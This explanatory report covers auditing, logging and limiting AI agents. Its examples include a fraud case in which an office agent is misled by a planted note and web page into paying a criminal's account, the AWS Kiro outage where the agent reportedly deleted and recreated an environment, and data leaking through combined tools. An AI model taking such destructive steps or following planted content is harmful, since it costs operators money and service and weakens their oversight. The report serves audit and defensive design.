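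These results are good evidence that speed is no obstacle to keeping strong records. They are weaker evidence of protection from attacks, because 48 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the calculation used earlier for 300 payments. If false alarms occurred independently, about 7% of runs with six harmless calls would have at least one call wrongly flagged.

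The experiments on missing logs cover a harder case, in which only the agents' final text survives. For example, an agent's report may end up in an email with no record of which agent wrote which part. The method uses a secret key to slightly change how likely each model is to choose particular words. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text that an auditor with the keys can search for.

The researchers tested groups of four to six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (short pieces of text) to the right agent. The passages it reconstructed overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. Its reconstruction of the order in which agents contributed scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity scale.

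In further tests, the researchers removed agents' names, shuffled the boundaries between their contributions or replaced sensitive details with placeholders. With all identities removed, their method scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on attribution to whole agents, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guesses among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure was stricter than a simple count of correct answers. Either way, a company could not fairly blame a supplier based on such a result.

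The method can recover who wrote a text but not what an agent did, so it might show which agent wrote "supplier verified" but not which account received the money. It works only if companies have already built the pattern into their models' output, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. It offers some help when records are missing, but a company would do much better to keep a proper trace.

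### One payment, three companies

Now suppose the new account number came with the invoice, and the office agent asked an outside firm's agent to check it. That agent asked an agent at a third company, which sells bank data.

1. The clerk asks the office agent to pay the invoice. The agent works with her login.
2. The office agent sends the invoice to the checking firm's agent and asks whether the supplier and account are genuine.
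3. The checking agent asks the bank-data agent about the account. It uses the checking firm's own subscription, so the request contains neither the clerk's name nor the employer's.
4. The bank-data agent replies that the account exists, which is true.
5. The checking agent reports "supplier and account verified".
6. The office agent pays.

The critical mistake is in step 5, where "the account exists" became "account verified". Nobody checked that the account belonged to Harlow. Yet each company's records may look fine by themselves:

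| Company | What its records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The clerk's request, the checking agent's report, the payment | Any sign of the bank-data agent or of what it checked |
| Checking firm | The office agent's request, the bank-data agent's answer, its own report | The clerk and the payment |
| Bank-data firm | A question about an account and a correct answer | The employer, the invoice and the reason for the question |

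Information about what was authorized is lost along with information about identity. The employer may have allowed the checking agent to read one supplier record, but the bank-data agent can verify only that the checking firm is a paying customer. The records are also hard to join because each firm gives the job its own task number.

An access token that names both the clerk and the office agent, as South recommends, would show where the request came from if each agent passed the token on. Signing requests and replies would let the receiver prove what the sender asked and the employer prove what the checking firm answered. If all three companies also used a common reference number, an investigator could match the messages and find the mistake in minutes. Few products work this way yet, although ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests.

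Large suppliers are starting to offer agent identities. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced on 1 December 2026 that every agent and sub-agent would get a verifiable identity with its own credentials. AWS had not yet explained how these identities would relate to customers' existing permissions. KBY Technologies points out that an agent with a broad role keeps its broad access, regardless of the name given to its identity.

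A signed statement can also be false. A signed "account verified" proves that the checking firm's agent sent those words, which helps the employer in a dispute but would not have stopped the payment. Nian and colleagues regard two problems as open: recording the full chain of delegation while a task is running, and reaching a joint verdict when each company has only part of the trace. Aegis itself records the agent that carried out an action more reliably than the agents that passed the task along.

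*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares agents with older systems on six properties that a record of a decision should have, including the context, the logic and any human override. A system of fixed rules supplies five of the six by design, while an agent supplies none of them fully. These ratings come from the author's own analysis, not from measurement. The paper also rates conventional machine learning closer to agents than to fixed rules, because nobody can read a learned model's logic as a list of rules, so by this standard the credit model is difficult to audit too.

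### The Kiro outage

A dispute at Amazon shows how attribution can fail even when one company owns the agent, the tools and the records. In mid-December 2025, AWS had an outage linked to Kiro, its AI coding agent. According to a Reuters summary of the Financial Times' account, carried by The Standard, a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times had four sources, according to The Decoder, and several Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

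Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The company nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

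Much of the disagreement is about which event to call the cause. With a narrower role, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. With the same role, the outage would also not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Both statements can be true, and Amazon's does not mention the deletion at all. A trace of the run could settle most of what remains:

- The engineers' request would show whether they had asked Kiro to rebuild the environment or only to fix a minor fault.
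- A copy of the role's permissions, next to the permissions the engineers were supposed to have, would confirm or refute the misconfiguration.
- The approval record would show whether anyone saw the plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out.
- The commands and their credentials would establish which actions were Kiro's and which were the engineers'.

If the engineers requested or knowingly approved the deletion, "user error" is a fair description. If they asked for a minor repair and Kiro deleted the environment without showing them its plan, the description leaves out an important cause. Checking Amazon's comparison with manual action would require knowing how often engineers with the same permissions respond to a similar fault by deleting the whole environment. AWS wrote an internal report on the incident but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues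 blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct.

A later dispute concerned an internal Amazon document about outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that the document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were due to discuss the document. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected a mistake in a draft. A protected version history, with a name and a reason for each change, would let an auditor check whether it did.

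### Grading the independence of an audit

Even with a complete trace, the verdict depends on who examines it and what they use to do so. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor (its "principal"), how separate the auditor's AI components are from the agent's, and how strong the evidence is.

| Grade | Principal | AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
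| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the organisation | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | A body appointed and paid by a third party | No shared learned components; fixed-rule checks on a separate data path | Records made inside hardware that certifies which code is running |

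The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because a failure on any one scale can spoil the audit. If an auditor does not disclose its AI components, the second score cannot exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, has to sign the opinion.

Suppose the employer's internal audit team examines the office agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the same connections to the company's data and the provider's ordinary logs. The scores are 1 for the principal, 0 for the components and 1 for the evidence, so the overall grade is

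min(1, 0, 1) = 0.

The paper also estimates how many missed faults such an audit would find. If the office agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults, 90 of them because of a weakness it shares with the auditing agent, the auditing agent misses the same 90. It catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. If the internal team reports 60% of those, 5.9 of the 100 missed faults come to light. The audit would not detect whether an operator had altered the logs.

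These inputs are assumed rather than measured, and other reasonable values would put the 5.9% figure anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The comparisons between set-ups are more robust. If the same internal team used another supplier's models, fixed-rule checks and certified records, it would report at least 51.6% of missed faults of every type considered, or 30.6% on more cautious assumptions. An outside firm with tamper-evident records but the agent's own model family would report only 8.9% for most types. A company that hires an outside auditor may get less than it expects if the auditor's software runs on the same model as the agent.

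Adding more AI auditors helps less than their number suggests. If each pair's mistakes have a correlation of ρ, then n auditors are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, gave about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. For the Harlow payment, a short program that compares the account paid with the account on file would be a better second auditor than another language model.

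Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% on the paper's worst-case measure, so a customer should ask for all three scores. High scores also don't guarantee a complete record. In a survey of 3,413 web addresses, a company excluded 82 because its readings might have been partial, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A signature on a truncated email would still be valid, even if the false account number was in the missing part. The protocol therefore requires each important record to show whether the observation finished and what it left out.

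### What Article 12 requires of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. To provide traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, the logs must help to identify situations that could create a risk or involve a substantial modification, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The Article specifies minimum log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

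The Act thus requires a log for an agent but leaves much of its content open. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, delegated tasks or the text a model received. The provider of a hiring agent could argue that a list of outputs and times is appropriate, while an auditor could reply that the list would not show why an applicant was dropped from the shortlist. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the Article does not require tamper-evident logs either, so a company could meet it with records that its staff can edit unnoticed.

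The retention rule is also poorly suited to delegation, because the employer does not control the bank-data firm's logs. None of these duties applies to the office agent while its purpose is limited to invoices and correspondence, because it is not high-risk. A record of the Harlow payment would therefore exist only if the company, its provider or its insurer chose to keep one.

### Privacy, storage and volume

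A complete trace of an office agent contains employees' requests, suppliers' bank details and possibly whole mailboxes. Nian and colleagues accept that keeping such a trace can conflict with data-protection law, which limits organisations to collecting the personal data they need. They suggest recording only what the rules require, removing sensitive details, encrypting the rest and storing digital fingerprints in place of some documents. But they do not establish which of these measures leave a record good enough for an audit.

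Removing a field from a trace can make it impossible to check whether the agent followed a rule. If the company deletes the account numbers, for example, nobody can check later whether the agent paid the right account. Software could compare the account numbers at the time of payment and keep only the result, although the auditor must then trust that software. The company could also encrypt personal details with a separate key and calculate the log's fingerprints from the encrypted text. Destroying the key later would make the details unreadable without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

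Storage is a smaller problem, at least for text. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each adds five kilobytes to the context. The additions total 200 kilobytes. A scaffold that saves the whole context at every step stores

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 kilobytes,

about 20 times as much, most of it repetition. At 10,000 runs a day, saving only the additions takes two gigabytes a day instead of 41. If the scaffold shortens or summarises the context during a run, the trace must record that too. Screenshots and large attachments would need far more space.

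A log that records only the actions that change something can leave out the source of an error. In the first version of the Harlow case, the false account number entered through a web page and a memory note, both of which the agent only read. Logging reads as well can make the record much larger. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Kiro's own service, where 96.9% of tool calls only read data. A sensible compromise is to keep full copies of outside text that reached the model before a payment, and only a reference and fingerprint for internal documents that the company stores anyway.

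Nobody can read 10,000 traces a day, but software can apply fixed rules to all of them and send human reviewers the few that break a rule or that the rules can't decide, along with a random sample of the rest. A language model can search for less clearly defined problems, as one did in Kapoor and colleagues' benchmark records, though a model from the same family as the agent may overlook the same things the agent does.

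### When a run can be replayed

One way to replay a run is to step through the recorded inputs and results without calling the model, which an investigator with a complete trace can always do. This shows what happened but cannot test what would have happened under different conditions.

An investigator can also give the recorded context back to the model and see what it does. This requires the same model version, instructions and settings, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The output can vary even when all of these are unchanged, so the investigator should run the step many times, with a simulated payment service in place of the real one.

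Such repetitions can provide evidence of cause, which the model's written reasoning cannot. If the model pays the false account in 46 of 50 repetitions with Monday's note in its context, and in none of 50 without it, the note almost certainly made the wrong payment much more likely. If the rate is the same either way, the investigator should look for another cause, whatever reasons the model gave.

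Running the task again with live tools is rarely useful. The web page may have changed, the invoice may already be marked as paid, and the agent could send the money twice. The employer also cannot rerun the checking firm's agent as it was that Friday. It can only feed the recorded reply back to its own office agent, which tests how that agent reacted to the words "account verified" but not why the checking agent wrote them.

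Solozobov distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it. A log that is sufficient to reproduce an output may not show whether the system had the right data or was fit for the task. Fifty identical wrong payments would show that the office agent consistently relies on its notes. To judge whether the agent should have been allowed to make payments based on those notes, an auditor needs the company's rules, the risk assessment behind the €5,000 limit and the name of the person who accepted it.

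## Limiting an agent so that its assessment stays valid

The payment service could have blocked the Harlow payment by rejecting every account missing from the supplier records. This check would have worked without anyone knowing how the model weighs a note against an invoice. With enough such limits, an assessment can stay valid even though nobody can predict the agent's individual runs.

### The operating envelope

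An operating envelope is the set of tools, permissions, data, tasks and delegations that an assessment covers. Aircraft have something similar, the range of speeds and altitudes within which their designers have shown that they fly safely. If E is the set of configurations that the assessor examined, the assessment covers a run only if

C(t) ∈ E at every step t,

and only if the assessor also considered that kind of task. E can contain many configurations. An assessor who has tested the office agent with an empty memory, a full one and several in between might reasonably accept any number of notes up to the maximum. But if the agent gains an unexamined tool halfway through a run, the rest of that run is outside the envelope.

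Telling a model to stay within limits does not enforce them. If the employer's instructions include "never pay more than €5,000", the model will usually comply, but an assessor can only estimate how often, and has to estimate it again after each model update. A payment service configured to reject larger amounts will block them whatever the model requests. Excluding a task in the provider's terms of service may affect the agent's legal class, but it does not stop the agent from doing the task.

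Nannini and colleagues call the stronger approach "privilege minimization outside the generative model". They argue that any European cybersecurity standard for tool-calling systems will have to deal with permissions in the system's architecture. South's report recommends that tool servers leave access decisions to a separate authorisation server, so that a company's administrators can set one policy for many tools.

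### Four limits

An assessor can work from a full description of an agent if its list of tools is fixed. If the office agent has six tools instead of twelve, the number of possible six-step sequences falls from nearly three million to 46,656. The tools must also be narrow, because a browser counts as one tool but gives the agent access to most of the web. South also warns that agents which operate a screen directly bypass the permission checks companies have built into their programming interfaces.

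Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake. If the payment service accepts only accounts on file and amounts up to €5,000, the worst single payment the agent can make without approval is €5,000 to a known supplier, who can return it. That limit is the same whichever model the agent uses, so this part of the assessment stays valid after a model update, although the tests of how well the agent matches invoices to orders may not.

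Requiring approval before an irreversible action puts a named person back in charge of it, provided that person sees the relevant facts. The company has to decide which actions need approval. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, and place agents that manage financial accounts in the second, where harm is significant but recoverable. Because an overpayment to Harlow can be recovered but a transfer to a criminal often cannot, the office agent's owner would do better to sort individual actions than to give the whole product one tier.

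The last limit is to stop the agent when its configuration leaves the assessed range. Before each run and each payment, software compares the model version, instructions and tool descriptions with the assessed snapshot. If anything differs, the agent stops and a clerk takes over. This keeps the documents consistent with the running system, but it can disrupt work. At the rate of change that Bharti found in the public registry, six tools on randomly chosen outside servers would have at least one changed entry in about 53% of months. A company that wants few interruptions therefore has to run its own copies of the tools in fixed versions. Doing so also helps with changes the comparison would miss, such as new code on a remote server when the tool's description stays the same.

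### Utah's acne pilot

A medical pilot in Utah combines most of these limits. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began offering an app, Nolla Derm, whose AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describe what happens:

1. A Utah resident aged 18 or over subscribes for $4.99 a month, proves their identity, consents and fills in a questionnaire.
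2. The patient scans their face from five angles.
3. The AI analyses the images and, within about 15 minutes of the start, produces a treatment plan. If appropriate, it adds a prescription from a short list of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin.
4. The patient reports progress every week. Those who do not improve go to a clinician, as does any case that needs a drug that isn't topical.

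The AI in Utah's acne prescription pilot handles only mild to moderate cases. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the office made with the state's licensing division and Nolla, sets the legal limits. For twelve months, the state relaxes some of its rules for services "solely as outlined in the Proposal", a document that includes Nolla's safety protocol. All parties must agree in writing to any change to the Proposal. The state expressly does not endorse the technology, and Nolla may not disclaim liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

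| Part of the boundary | What the pilot fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mild to moderate acne in adults | Where the AI draws the line between moderate and severe |
| Actions | A topical treatment from the list, or referral to a clinician | Which treatment it chooses |
| Incoming data | Questionnaire, medical history, face scan | What patients leave out; light and camera |
| Outgoing data | Permitted recipients, such as pharmacies and auditors | Which of them receive a particular record |
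| Model and software | Whatever the Proposal specifies | Anything it leaves open |

The last row matters most for whether the assessment stays valid. The agreement calls for software integrity checks where they apply, which can reveal an unauthorised change. But whether Nolla needs the state's signature to replace the model depends on how precisely the Proposal describes the current model.

Nolla's system is closer to the credit model than to a general agent because its inputs are so regular and its possible actions so few. It does not need to read web pages or emails from strangers. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a narrow system can act under conventional supervision, but much weaker evidence about agents with many tools.

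### What the staged review can detect

Nolla releases the system in three stages. In the first, according to ABC News, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

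The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The third stage cannot begin before 28 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on how the lightest supervision works.

The agreement target is reasonably good at stopping a poor system. If physicians would accept only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, they would accept at least 95 of the first 100 about 6% of the time. A system with a long-run acceptance rate of exactly 95% would pass about 62% of the time.

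Rare harm is much harder to rule out. By the calculation used earlier for wrong payments, if none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%.

An overall percentage can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose one patient in 20 has very dark skin and the AI misjudges their photographs. Physicians could reject the AI's choice for all of the roughly five such patients in the first 100, and the AI could still reach 95%. They would probably notice the pattern, but the target alone would not stop the pilot. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases could reveal such a problem if they included enough patients from each group, although stored cases cannot reveal new side effects.

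Utah's earlier pilot handles this better in one respect. In that pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of 191, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Good results with blood-pressure tablets therefore cannot replace evidence on antidepressants.

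Some mistakes can get through even when a physician reviews every case. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI will not learn about an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. A review within a week can show that a prescription was reasonable, but not whether the cream worked, because that may take months to become clear. The weekly check-ins are more useful for tracking whether the treatment is working.

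In the third stage, a mistake that the patient does not notice may stay hidden for some time. If the AI makes k such mistakes in a month, the chance that the 10% sample includes at least one is about

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

or 10% for a single mistake and 65% for ten. If Nolla replaced the model during this stage, the 500 fully reviewed cases would describe the old version, and the sample might take months to expose a new fault. Returning to the first stage after a significant update would avoid this.

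Restricting an agent to a short list of drugs has not satisfied every critic. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 members signed the letter. According to Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents were rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk" in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions. KSL reports that members of the board helped develop the Nolla pilot.

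### The office agent inside an envelope

The office agent's owner can set similar limits. The six tools in the new version are the ones it used for the Monday invoice.

| Component | Original agent | Inside the envelope | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Twelve | Search mail, read mail, look up orders, look up suppliers, convert currencies, pay | Write emails, use shared files, browse the web, read the calendar |
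| Payments without approval | Up to €5,000 each, to any account | Up to €5,000 per supplier per week, to accounts on file | Pay a new supplier or a new account |
| Memory | Any notes | Each supplier's currency and invoice layout | Remember anything else a supplier has written |
| Other agents | An outside supplier-checking agent | None | Have a new supplier checked |
| Model and scaffold | Current versions | Assessed versions | Use an update before it has passed the tests |

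The agent loses all its correspondence work. It can't query a price that differs from the order, so it returns the invoice to a clerk with an explanation. It also can't rank the personnel manager's 80 job applications, because it no longer has access to the folder.

In both versions of the Harlow case, the payment service would now reject the new account number, and a clerk would telephone Harlow. The remaining risk is that a criminal persuades whoever maintains the supplier records to change Harlow's account number, and the agent then pays the criminal. Companies faced that fraud long before they had agents, and the usual remedy is to have a second person confirm the change.

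Staged release needs adjusting for payments because the company may never recover money sent to the wrong account, whereas a patient can stop using the wrong cream. Reviewing payments a week later is therefore too late. The company could have clerks approve the first 100 payments, then hold each of the next 400 for a day while a clerk reviews it. At 200 invoices a month, the two stages would take two and a half months. As in the Doctronic pilot, the company should set a minimum number of reviews for each kind of invoice, since checking 100 invoices in euros reveals little about how the agent handles those in dollars. Syed and colleagues recommend decision gates throughout an agent's life, from specification to monitoring, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework in practice.

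### The value that limits remove

People buy a general agent because it can do things they did not plan for. According to South's report, authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. An owner who doesn't know next week's tasks must either grant too much access now or interrupt the agent later to grant more.

How much value the limits remove depends on the agent's work. If 30 of the office agent's 200 monthly invoices fall outside the limits and each takes a clerk ten minutes, the limits add five hours of work a month, which is little compared with a single wrong payment of €4,200. The same limits would remove most of the reason for having a personal agent bought to handle whatever comes up.

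The limits on an agent can also widen as evidence accumulates. Fadul hopes to extend acne treatment to patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Under the agreement, Nolla would have to amend the Proposal first. Utah has so far added uses separately. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists new pilots for acne, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

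The office agent's owner could likewise add a second agent, which can write emails but cannot make payments, to handle the correspondence that the first agent no longer can. But if the two agents exchange information, someone has to assess them together.

### Approval that becomes routine

South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, which is likely to make reflexive approval more common. Syed and colleagues identify approval fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily) as the typical weaknesses of systems that keep a person in the loop. These concerns are well founded, but neither South nor Syed and colleagues measure how quickly people who approve agents' actions stop paying attention.

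The number of requests is the easiest thing to change. Utah's first stage covers 100 patients over at least four weeks, or about 25 prescriptions a week, which should not exhaust two physicians. The redesigned office agent would ask only about payments outside its limits. As South suggests, a central policy can settle routine permissions once, so that people can focus on unusual cases.

Automation bias can affect even a careful reviewer with few cases. If Nolla's physicians see the AI's prescription before deciding on their own, some of the 95% agreement may reflect deference. The second physician adds little protection if both defer in the same cases. Nolla could test for deference by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice. The office agent's owner could occasionally add a false invoice to the approval queue and record whether the clerk rejects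 it. The payment service would be set to block the invoice either way.

### Permitted actions that combine badly

An agent can cause harm without taking a forbidden action. Syed and colleagues note that failures often cross the boundaries between an agent's components. Their examples include an agent that sends personal data to an outside search service and a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls. In the original office agent, reading mail and fetching web pages are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can put a confidential price into a web address and so send it to the site's owner.

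Such combinations are easier to find when an agent has fewer tools. Twelve tools form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, whereas six form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, few enough for an assessor to consider each one. Some harm comes from repeating a single action, so the new payment limit applies to a supplier's weekly total, and splitting an €8,400 invoice into two payments no longer avoids approval. The company also needs a daily limit across all suppliers, since 40 correct payments in one morning could empty its account.

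The assessor may still overlook a combination. Even the redesigned agent can read confidential mail and send text outside the company, because a bank transfer carries a short message to the recipient. The payment service can close that channel by filling in the message with the invoice number instead of letting the agent write it.
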